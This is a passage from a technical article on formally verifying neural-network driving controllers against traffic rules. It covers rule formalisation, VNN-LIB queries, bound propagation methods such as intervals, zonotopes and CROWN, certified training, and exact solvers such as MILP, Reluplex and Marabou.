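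Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out that RSS has no legal basis either, because its designers did not derive it from national law. The RSS distance is popular because it is explicit and easy to put into a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), for instance, uses it to define when a traffic scenario becomes critical. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* (2019) wrote the RSS rules in STL, checked them against selected traffic scenarios, and found few violations. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 37% of drivers failed R_G1, because the two studies used different rules and traffic data, and the 2019 result holds only for its own vehicle parameters and response times.

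### When two rules collide

Choosing numbers separately for each rule can make the rules contradict each other. The Munich rules include a ban on unnecessary braking, R_G2. If a car already keeps a safe distance, it may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead. Suppose an engineer combines this ban, with its safe distance of 9 m, with a rule that the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more within the RSS distance of 78 m. If both cars are cruising at 25 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the second rule requires braking of at least 4 m/s², but the first allows no more than 2 m/s². No output satisfies both, so a verifier will find a counterexample for any network. The engineer can remove this conflict by using the same distance in both rules.

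Other conflicts come from the traffic situation, and no choice of numbers removes them. If a van has broken down beside a solid line, the car must either cross the line or wait behind the van indefinitely. Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019 for cases like this. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance. Each rule gives every possible path of the car a violation score, which is zero if the path obeys the rule. The better of two paths is the one with the lower score on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked against each other, and then it may not determine which of two paths is better.

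Mehdipour and colleagues give a possible order in which clearance to pedestrians comes first, then staying in the lane, then the speed limit. Under this order, a car that must either pass a pedestrian half a metre too close or move half a metre over the lane marking should cross the marking. Priorities can also express exceptions. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes work on Queensland's overtaking rules in which the researchers resolve exceptions and conflicts by ranking the rules.

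*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each rule a weight and adds up the weighted violations, for policies that drive in a racing game and steer a small robot. Weights allow trade-offs that a ranking forbids. If clearance has a weight of 10 and lane-keeping a weight of 1, six units of lane violation outweigh half a unit of clearance violation, so the total favours passing too close to the pedestrian. But a ranking that puts clearance first accepts any amount of lane violation to gain a centimetre of clearance. Mehdipour and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how, or how far, automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules.

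A ranking of rules compares paths, but a verifier needs a condition that an output either meets or fails. One way to get such a condition is to turn the ranking into exceptions. Let $Y_1$ be the outputs that the more important rule permits in a given situation, and $Y_2$ those that the less important rule permits. If the two sets overlap, the property requires an output in both. If they don't, it requires only an output in $Y_1$. The engineer has to work out beforehand in which situations the sets overlap, which becomes laborious with many rules.

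### Translating rules with language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow and requires people who know both the law and the logic, so researchers have tried to automate it. Older translation programs either accept only a restricted form of English or match each sentence to a known pattern and fill in the blanks. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common approach and do better than earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

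TR2MTL, a system by Manas, Paschke and a colleague, translates rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic (MTL). *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, gives its accuracy as 72.91% with GPT-4 when the prompt contained worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step. At that rate, if errors were independent, the system would translate all ten rules in a set of ten correctly about 4% of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) breaks the translation of traffic rules into four stages and targets Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, instead of temporal logic.

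Errors that make a rule too strict are easier to catch than errors that make it too lax. If a translator drops an exception, the verifier will probably produce a counterexample that looks like legal driving, and someone will then check the formula. If the translator adds an exception that the law does not contain, the verifier may well return "proved", which gives nobody a reason to check the formula.

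Human experts make mistakes too. In their definition of unnecessary braking, Maierhofer and colleagues wrote "if the car is braking, then" where they seem to have meant "the car is braking, and". Read literally, the definition counts every car that isn't braking as braking unnecessarily. They report that 95% of the recorded vehicles complied with the rule, so their software must have used the intended version. Running a new formula on ordinary traffic is an easy way to catch such mistakes, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

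A language model can also propose the driving decisions being checked, as in *SanDRA* (2025), where a separate program tests them against formalised rules, with R_G1 as the running example. Its designers used a formula that people had written by hand five years earlier instead of putting the rules into the model's prompt, because they feared that the model would interpret the rules ambiguously.

### From the rule to a query

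R_G1 covers a whole drive, but the verifiers described in the next sections check one network decision at a time, so the rule has to be turned into conditions on single decisions. A small network that controls following distance can serve as an example. Its inputs are the gap to the car ahead in metres, the speed of its own car and the speed of the car ahead. Its output is an acceleration in m/s², negative for braking.

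The operator $\mathbf{G}$ ("at all times") needs no special handling because the network has no memory and computes the same function at every moment. If a property holds for every input in $X$, it holds at every moment of the drive when the input lies in $X$.

The cut-in exception is harder to include because it refers to the past three seconds, while the network's inputs describe only the present. The engineer could train the network with an additional input, the time since the last cut-in, or could drop the exception. Dropping it makes the property stricter than the rule, so a proof still holds for the rule, but a counterexample may be a situation the rule allows, in which another driver has just cut in and the car still has time to fall back.

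The conclusion of the rule needs the largest change. "The car keeps a safe distance" describes the situation on the road, and the network's output cannot instantly change the gap. The engineer therefore has to replace this conclusion with a condition on the output, for example that the network must command braking of at least 4 m/s² whenever the car is closer than the safe distance. This new rule is stricter than RSS in one respect, because RSS allows a response time before braking starts.

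Verifiers work most easily with a box, which is a fixed range for each input. The inputs for which the gap is too small don't form a box, because the safe distance depends on the squares of both speeds. If both speeds range from 24 to 26 m/s and the other values stay as in the worked example, the safe distance is smallest, at 67.25 m, when the car drives at 24 m/s behind one at 26 m/s, and largest, at 89 m, when the speeds are swapped. A box with gaps up to 67.25 m contains only unsafe situations but misses others, such as an 80 m gap when the car drives at 26 m/s behind one at 24 m/s. A box with gaps up to 89 m includes every unsafe situation in these speed ranges, but also safe ones in which the network has no duty to brake.

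Smaller boxes reduce this problem. If each speed range is 0.5 m/s wide instead of 2 m/s, the two limits are about 75 and 81 m around 25 m/s, but the engineer needs 16 boxes for each one used before.

Finally, the engineer negates the condition on the output. The property says that the acceleration is at most −4, so the query asks for an input in the box with an output above −4. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, it looks like this:

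```
(declare-network follower
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))      ; gap in metres
(assert (<= X[0] 67.25))
(assert (>= X[1] 24.0))     ; own speed in m/s
(assert (<= X[1] 26.0))
(assert (>= X[2] 24.0))     ; speed of the car ahead
(assert (<= X[2] 26.0))
(assert (> Y[0] -4.0))      ; the car brakes too weakly
```

A complete file also starts with a line giving the language version, and the network is in a separate file. A real network usually takes scaled inputs, so the engineer must scale the limits in the same way. The assertions together define a counterexample, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on the annual contest for verification tools. The query for the small lane-change network from the first section has the same form,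 with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the final assertion `(> Y[0] 2.5)`.

A proof of the following-distance property would show much less than R_G1 requires. It would not show that the gap ever recovers, which depends on how the two cars move after the decision and needs an analysis over time. It would cover only one vehicle ahead, whereas R_G1 applies to every vehicle within sensor range, and it would assume that the measured gap and speeds are correct. Checks on a single output capture even less of a rule that consists mainly of a deadline. They can't establish whether a car will stop within five seconds, since a network that brakes gently at every step might or might not stop the car in time.

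### Limits of the format, and what version 2.0 changed

VNN-LIB gave developers of verifiers a common language, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists faults in its first version. The first version had no formal syntax, so tools implemented incompatible variants. It did not precisely define the mathematical meaning of a query. It also allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array.

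Many tools take separate conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, so a rule that compares the two doesn't fit. Engineers have got around this by changing the network instead of the query. Suppose a network outputs a target speed that must not exceed the speed of the car ahead, which is an input $s$. The engineer can add a path that carries $s$ unchanged to a second output, so that the condition involves only outputs. Two ReLUs in each layer are enough for this, because $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$.

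A similar trick works for functions that the query language lacks. VNN-LIB has addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, but no sine. If a network outputs a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$, the speed towards the next lane is $v \sin\theta$. The engineer can add a layer that computes this value and set a limit on it. The enlarged network is no longer piecewise linear, so the verifier must handle sines. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, supports trigonometric functions.

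To check rules that involve several networks, engineers have merged the networks into a single file. The release note *CAISAR release 2.0* describes a verification platform that does this automatically and builds parts of the specification into the new network. Roy and colleagues object that the merged network is not the one that runs in the product. The same objection applies to added paths and layers, so the developer has to show that the changes did not alter the original computation. Merging also prevents a solver from reusing information derived from one copy of a network on another.

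Version 2.0 removes the need for some of these workarounds. Daggitt (2025) announced it in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can set conditions on values inside a network. It can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, which makes it possible to compare two runs. This is useful for vague rules. The law does not fix a sufficient distance, but a shorter gap should surely never make the car brake less, and an engineer can check that without choosing a distance at all:

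```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input A real [3])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input C real [3])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))     ; the first gap is no longer
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))     ; the speeds are the same
(assert (== A[2] C[2]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))      ; yet the car brakes less
```

Once this query includes input ranges, a verifier can use it to search for two situations that differ only in the gap, with the network braking less at the shorter gap. A related declaration covers two networks with the same structure but different weights. A developer can use it to prove that a retrained network's outputs stay close to its predecessor's on a given set of inputs.

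The new version also requires the user to declare the type of numbers in a query. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, while many solvers treat the numbers as exact. The word `real` in the queries above explicitly allows a solver to do this, and the user accepts that rounding may make the verdict wrong. A user unwilling to accept that risk declares a floating-point type instead, and then needs a tool that accounts for rounding.

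Roy and colleagues mention multiple networks, conditions on inner values and non-linear arithmetic as features of the standard that a solver does not have to support. Non-linear arithmetic matters for the RSS rule because it would let an engineer write the distance into the query exactly, including the squared terms, without using the boxes. By May 2026, several leading teams had committed to the new version, and the plan was to use it for benchmarks in that year's competition. For older tools, *VNN-LIB Python* converts new queries into the format of earlier competitions.

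Engineers who prefer not to write such files by hand can use Vehicle, a language that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues presented in 2025. The user states a property once, and a compiler translates it for each tool. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrated Vehicle on a simple car steered by a neural network with imperfect information about its surroundings.

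## Static analysis: bounding all outputs at once

To answer a query, static analysis starts from a shape that contains every input in the set. For the small lane-change network, this is the square of all pairs $(a, b)$ between −1 and 1. The verifier computes what each layer does to the shape. If it can't store the resulting shape exactly, it stores a larger one that contains it. After the last layer, it has a shape containing every output the network can produce from these inputs, and usually some that it can't. If every output in this shape obeys the rule, the network obeys it for every input in the set.

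This method is called abstract interpretation, and programmers used it on ordinary software long before anyone tried it on neural networks. It is sound as long as no step excludes a reachable value. But if part of the final shape breaks the rule, the network may never produce any of the outputs in that part, so the verdict is "unknown".

Weighted sums are fairly easy to handle, but ReLUs are harder. Suppose the verifier has computed that a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is always on, and if $u \le 0$, it is always off, so neither case requires enlargement. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU may be on or off, so the verifier has to use a relaxation. Such a neuron is called unstable. Both ReLUs in the small network are unstable, because $a + b$ and $a - b$ each range from −2 to 2.

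### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the weighted sums have midpoints $W\mu + c$ and half-widths $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The verifier then applies the ReLU to both limits, so an unstable neuron gets the range from 0 to $u$.

In the small network, each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, so $y$ lies between 0 and 4. Because the rule's limit of 2.5 falls within that range, the verdict is "unknown".

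This calculation, known as interval bound propagation, takes very little computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) reports that interval arithmetic on matrices takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary matrix arithmetic, so bounding every output takes about as long as a few test runs. But the resulting bounds are loose. For $y$ to reach 4, both ReLUs would have to output 2. The left one does so only at $a = b = 1$, and the right one only at $a = 1$, $b = -1$. A box doesn't capture how neurons vary together, so it can't exclude this combination.

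### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope keeps such a record by expressing each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that each range over $[-1, 1]$. In the small network, $a$ and $b$ can be the shared variables, and the sums $a + b$ and $a - b$ already have the right form. Adding and scaling such expressions introduces no approximation error.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, set out the lines that the main methods use at an unstable ReLU. DeepZ, a method based on zonotopes, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

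$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \lambda (z - l), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, these are $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$. To cover the band between them, the verifier adds a new variable $e$ for each ReLU and replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z/2 + 1/2 + e/2$. The output becomes

$$y = a + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2,$$

which lies between −1 and 3. The variable $b$ has cancelled out, which is why the upper limit is lower than with intervals.

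DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, use the same upper line but don't require the lower one to be parallel to it. Their lower line is either 0 or $z$, whichever leaves less area between the lines. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, a ReLU that enters with a positive weight gets its upper line and one with a negative weight gets its lower line. In the small network both weights are positive:

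$$y \;\le\; \left(\frac{a+b}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{a-b}{2} + 1\right) = a + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The substitution has to go all the way back to $a$ and $b$ to get the tighter bound. A verifier that stopped at the two sums and put in 2 for each would get 4 again. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as the part of DeepPoly that takes the most computation. A tool can save time by going back through fewer layers, but this gives a looser bound.

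| Shape | Lower limit on an unstable ReLU | Upper limit | Resulting range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 | $u$ | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | $\lambda z$ | $\lambda(z - l)$ | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | 0 if $-l \ge u$, otherwise $z$ | $\lambda(z - l)$ | 0 to 3 |

The zonotope is a more elaborate shape than the plain interval, but its lower limit here is worse. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also compute the interval and keep whichever limit is tighter.

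The upper limit of 3 is still above 2.5, so the verdict remains "unknown". That limit doesn't show a violation either. For example, the bound $a + 2$ equals 3 at the input (1, 0), but the network's output is 2. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) call such an input a spurious counterexample, because it breaks the rule in the enlarged version of the network but not in the network itself.

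A "proved" verdict can be trusted only if these lines enclose the ReLU and the similar rules for every other kind of layer also hold. Developers usually prove this on paper. Singh and colleagues designed a small language for writing such rules, in which DeepPoly takes 13 lines of code instead of thousands. A solver automatically checks that the rules are sound for any network up to a chosen size. The check covers only those 13 lines, so a programming error in the much longer code that a developer runs could still produce a false proof.

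### Where the slack comes from

At the corner (1, 1) the network outputs 2, its maximum, while the linear bound is 3. The left-hand sum is 2, and its upper line also gives 2. The whole error comes from the right-hand ReLU, which outputs 0 for a sum of 0, while its upper line gives 1.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is $-ul/(u-l)$. This gap is 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, 1 for inputs between −2 and 2, and 2 for inputs between −4 and 4. A larger input set therefore loosens the bound at every unstable neuron and makes more neurons unstable. On a smaller set, the gap can disappear. If $a$ lies between 0.6 and 1 and $b$ between −0.5 and 0.5, both sums stay positive, and the analysis returns the exact answer $y = 2a$. This is why tools split a large set into smaller ones.

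Depth makes the bounds looser because each layer's ranges depend on those before it. Suppose the small network had another ReLU with the input $y - 2.5$. It would always be off, since $y$ never exceeds 2. But a verifier that has only established $y \le 3$ must allow for an input of up to 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable and its output as anything from 0 to 0.5. If the next layer multiplies that output by 10, the error grows to 5.

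In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the slack on a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The rule required the network to classify an image correctly even if every pixel changed by up to a stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the images where an attack program found a violation with those where the tightest relaxation of single ReLUs gave no proof.

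| Largest change per pixel | Attack found a violation | No proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 98% |

Some of the unproved images may have violations that the attack missed. But at 0.02, an exact solver showed that at most 13% of the images violate the rule, so most of the difference in that row is slack.

Input sets for traffic rules can be much wider than this. The box for the following-distance network in the previous section covers every gap from 0 to 67 m. But that network has only three inputs, while an image has hundreds of pixels, so the figures for digits are a poor guide to how loose its bounds would be.

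### Adjusting the slopes

DeepPoly uses a rule of thumb to choose 0 or $z$ as the lower line, but any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, because $\alpha z \le z$ when $z$ is positive and $\alpha z \le 0$ when it is negative. α-CROWN gives each unstable neuron its own $\alpha$ and adjusts these values to improve the final bound.

To see how this helps, take a different rule for the small network, $y \ge a$. The lower lines give

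$$y - a \;\ge\; (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1)\,a + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,b.$$

If both slopes are 0, as DeepPoly would choose, or both are 1, the right-hand side can fall to −1 and the verdict is "unknown". With both slopes at 1/2, the right-hand side is zero for every input, which proves the rule. α-CROWN searches for such values by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that training uses. By raising both slopes together from 0 to 1/2, it would move the bound from −1 to 0. Every pair of slopes along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

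In deeper networks, α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes used to compute the ranges of the intermediate layers, as Kaulen and colleagues explain in their report on the 2025 competition. Narrower ranges in those layers shrink the gaps at later ReLUs. For the original rule, $y \le 2.5$, adjusting the slopes leaves the bound at 3, because only the upper lines enter the calculation.

### The convex relaxation barrier

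The upper line and the two lower lines, 0 and $z$, form a triangle around an unstable ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. A linear-programming solver can find the best bound that the triangles allow. For the small network, this bound is again 3, reached at the input (1, 0), where both sums are 1 and the triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5.

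Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including intervals, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, can never give tighter bounds than the triangles. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. To test whether it matters in practice, they computed the best triangle bounds for a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster. The improvement was small: in the digit network at a pixel change of 0.03, a fast method left 76% of images unproved and the triangles left 66%, while the attack succeeded on 20%. Making these methods faster or choosing their lines better will therefore not close the gap between the images left unproved and those the attack can change.

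One way past the barrier is to use more information about each neuron's inputs. The triangle for the left-hand ReLU uses only the fact that $a + b$ lies between −2 and 2. But $a$ is at most 1, so $a + b \le 1 + b$, and $1 + b$ is never negative. Hence $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) \le 1 + b$. In the same way, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) \le 1 - b$. Adding the two gives

$$y \;\le\; (1 + b) + (1 - b) = 2,$$

and the rule is proved.

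These inequalities belong to a family that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived for ReLUs with any number of inputs. The family can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but their algorithm finds the most useful inequality in linear time, so a verifier can add inequalities as needed. They tested a fast version and a slower one based on linear programming. The results below are for a digit network with six layers of 100 neurons and a pixel change of 0.026.

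| Method | Images proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 |
| New inequalities, fast version | 279 | 8.7 |
| Triangles, best possible bound | 201 | 50.5 |
| New inequalities with linear programming | 429 | 136.7 |

The fast version proved more images than the triangles did, in about a sixth of the time. An attack failed on 842 images, so even the best method in the table may have missed half of the provable ones. The advantage was smaller on some other networks. On a photograph classifier trained to resist attacks, the four methods proved between 359 and 398 images.

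Another approach analyzes several neurons together. In the small network, the absolute values of $a + b$ and $a - b$ add up to at most 2, so analyzing the two ReLUs jointly also gives $y \le 2$. kPoly, which uses this approach, verified 441 images on the six-layer network.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even with joint analysis, the best convex relaxation of whole layers can give bounds that are wrong by any amount. In their example, the first layer and its ReLUs turn a square of inputs into a triangle with two thin arms. The smallest convex region around this shape includes the point (1, 1), which no input reaches. The later layers would output 0 there, but their minimum over the points that inputs do reach is 1. Relaxing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers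 the entire network, which amounts to solving the original question.

The theorem by Mao and colleagues rules out a complete verifier that relies on convex relaxation alone. But they constructed their networks to make the relaxation fail, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the error is for a typical trained network.

### Training a network that is easy to bound

So far the network has been fixed and the verifier has had to cope with it. A developer who is free to retrain can instead look for a network with tight bounds. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. Training with interval bound propagation adds a second loss, calculated from the worst output that the intervals allow for a whole set of inputs around each example:

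$$\text{loss} = \kappa \cdot \text{ordinary loss} + (1 - \kappa) \cdot \text{worst-case loss}.$$

The developer usually starts with $\kappa = 1$ and tiny input sets, then gradually lowers $\kappa$ and enlarges the sets.

The small network shows why this can make a network less useful. Interval bounds give $y \le 4$ because $b$ enters the two sums with opposite signs. A network that computed $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ would have the same true maximum of 2, and interval bounds would give exactly 2. But it would ignore $b$, the speed of the other vehicle. At the input (0.2, 0.6), it would output 0.4 m/s, while the original network outputs 0.8 m/s.

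Salman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two digit networks of the same size, again with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested at a pixel change of 0.1. The triangles left 62% of images unproved for the network trained to resist attacks, but only 17% for the one trained with linear bounds, close to the exact figure of 14%. The error on unaltered images rose from 3.3% to 4.1%, which many developers would accept. This error rises steeply with the size of the input set used in training, reaching 15.7% for a change of 0.2 and 68% for 0.4.

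Newer methods try to reduce this drawback. SABR propagates a smaller box inside each input set, placed where an attack does the most damage. MTL-IBP mixes the worst-case loss with the loss under attack. Both still use intervals, which surprisingly work better in training than tighter relaxations do. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. They measured accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, the share of images that a network provably classifies correctly throughout the input set.

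SABR beat the best earlier results by more than 1% on both measures for a pixel change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained nearly 6% on unaltered images from better tuning alone. Progress has stalled at 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and plain interval training is still among the best methods there for a developer who puts ordinary accuracy first.

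Researchers are prepared to give up considerable accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos set minimums to keep their search away from useless networks, and at 8/255 these were only 40% ordinary accuracy and 25% certified accuracy. The networks they selected could do better, but such low minimums would make little sense if good accuracy were easy to combine with proofs. Published results also tend to be too favourable, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images, the results were always worse.

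Developers could in principle use the same training for a traffic rule. For the following-distance network, they would compute an interval for the acceleration over the whole box of short gaps and penalise any part of the interval above −4 m/s². The loss of accuracy might be smaller than for photographs, since the rule requires firm braking throughout the box and good training data should show much the same. But results from image classifiers can't show whether it would be, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of input set.

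### Tools that compute these bounds

auto_LiRPA is a software library that computes linear bounds of the CROWN type on graphics processors. It accepts most common kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. It is also the foundation of α,β-CROWN, which adds the optimised slopes.

PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, computes the reachable outputs with several kinds of zonotope. Its bounds account for floating-point rounding. It came third in the 2025 competition and is closed source.

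CORA comes from the Technical University of Munich, where Althoff's group also formalised the traffic rules of the previous section. It passes large batches of zonotopes through a network at once and can use them for training as well as for proofs. It can also follow a vehicle over time as a network steers it. CORA runs in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and came fourth.

All three teams' competition tools split the problem into smaller cases when the first bounds are too loose to decide it.

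## Symbolic reasoning: deciding the question exactly

The best triangle relaxation shows only that the small lane-change network's output stays at or below 3 m/s, so the rule $y \le 2.5$ remains undecided. The error arises because the triangle allows outputs that a ReLU never produces for a given input. Symbolic reasoning excludes these outputs by writing each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, on and off, and a solver then works through the choices.

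### A switch for each ReLU

Mixed-integer linear programming is one way to write such a choice. A solver looks for the largest value of a linear expression under a list of linear inequalities, with the condition that some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with an input $z$ between −2 and 2 and an output $h$, the engineer adds a switch $d$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 2d, \qquad h \le z + 2(1 - d).$$

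Setting $d = 1$ represents a ReLU that is on. The last inequality becomes $h \le z$, which together with $h \ge z$ forces $h = z$, and $z$ can't be negative because $h$ can't be. Setting $d = 0$ represents a ReLU that is off. The third inequality becomes $h \le 0$, so $h$ must be 0 and $z$ can't be positive.

The small network needs two switches, $d_1$ for the left-hand ReLU and $d_2$ for the right-hand one. The solver first lets both take any value between 0 and 1, because the problem is then an ordinary linear program and easy to solve. The maximum is 3, at the input (1, 0), with both switches at 3/4. It matches the triangle bound because the four inequalities describe exactly the triangle when $d$ may be a fraction. The solver then restores the whole numbers one switch at a time, a procedure known as branch and bound:

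| Left-hand switch $d_1$ | Right-hand switch $d_2$ | Largest $y$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraction allowed | fraction allowed | 3 | split on $d_1$ |
| 0 | fraction allowed | 2 | stop, since 2 is below 2.5 |
| 1 | fraction allowed | 3 | split on $d_2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | stop |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stop |

When the switches must be whole numbers, the maximum is 2, which proves the rule. The solver did not need to split on $d_2$ when the left-hand ReLU was off, because the bound for that case was already low enough. In a large network, one such bound can eliminate an enormous number of activation patterns.

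The highway study used a version of this encoding that three of the eight fortiss researchers, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, developed in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017). Their version uses a constant $M$ in place of the 2 in the inequalities above. $M$ must be at least as large as the magnitude of any value the neuron can take, but a needlessly large $M$ weakens the fractional bound. With $M = 10$, the first bound for the small network is 11 instead of 3. The bound for the case with the left-hand ReLU off rises from 2 to 6, so the solver has to split there as well before reaching the same final answer of 2.

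They therefore first use interval arithmetic to find a small $M$ for each neuron. The same intervals show that some ReLUs are always on or always off and so need no switch. With these and other improvements, the solver ran about 100 times faster than with a plain encoding. The method also handles arctangent networks, but it replaces the arctangent with a quadratic formula that is off by up to 0.0038, so the result is approximate.

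Mixed-integer programming is still in use. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds by static analysis.

### Splitting only when necessary

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is another way to search for a counterexample. An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised program for arithmetic. An engineer can encode a ReLU as "either $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$, or $z < 0$ and $h = 0$". But a general SMT solver may have to try up to $2^N$ combinations for $N$ ReLUs, which in practice limits it to very small networks.

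*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that gives every variable a value and then repairs the violated conditions one at a time. Reluplex uses separate variables for the input and output of each ReLU, and their values can disagree until a later repair.

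Suppose the limit for the small network is the stricter one, 1.5 m/s. Four tests covering every activation pattern missed the violation of this limit. The query is whether any input gives $y \ge 1.6$. In the table, $z_1$ and $h_1$ are the input and output of the left-hand ReLU, and $z_2$ and $h_2$ are those of the right-hand one. Each row combines several solver steps.

| Repair | $a$ | $b$ | $z_1$ | $h_1$ | $z_2$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Still broken |
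|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is too low |
| Raise $y$ and $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | left-hand ReLU |
| Raise $z_1$ by changing $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | right-hand ReLU |
| Raise $h_2$ and $y$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | nothing |

The input (1, 0.6) is a counterexample, and the solver found it without deciding in advance whether either ReLU was on. If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits it into two cases, on and off. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs, a number they found by experiment.

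When no counterexample exists, most of the savings come from tightening bounds during the search. With the original limit of 2.5, a counterexample needs $h_1 + h_2 > 2.5$. Neither ReLU can output more than 2, so each must output more than 0.5. Both are then on, and the network computes $y = 2a$, which is at most 2. This contradiction proves the rule without any splits. Larger networks need some splits, but Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

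Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex method is sound and complete, but their implementation offers weaker assurance. It uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would usually make it at least ten times slower. Rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, so the program checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. The researchers acknowledge that this raises confidence in a verdict but doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct.

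Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce evidence for its verdicts. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an optional certificate that lists the cases the solver considered and gives an arithmetic reason why each contains no counterexample. For the small network with both ReLUs on, the reason would be that $y = 2a$ and $a \le 1$. A separate program can check every reason without repeating the search, so the developer needs to trust only that program. In the 2024 version, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features and not when it ran several solvers in parallel.

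Marabou also now adds up, by default, how far all the ReLUs are from their correct outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing them one by one. It splits the ReLU that affects this total most. Each time it reaches a new case, it recomputes the bounds with DeepPoly-style static analysis. An optional mode passes the query to Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, because each approach can solve problems on which the other is slow. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition. *Conv-Reluplex*, a separate project, extends the original method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

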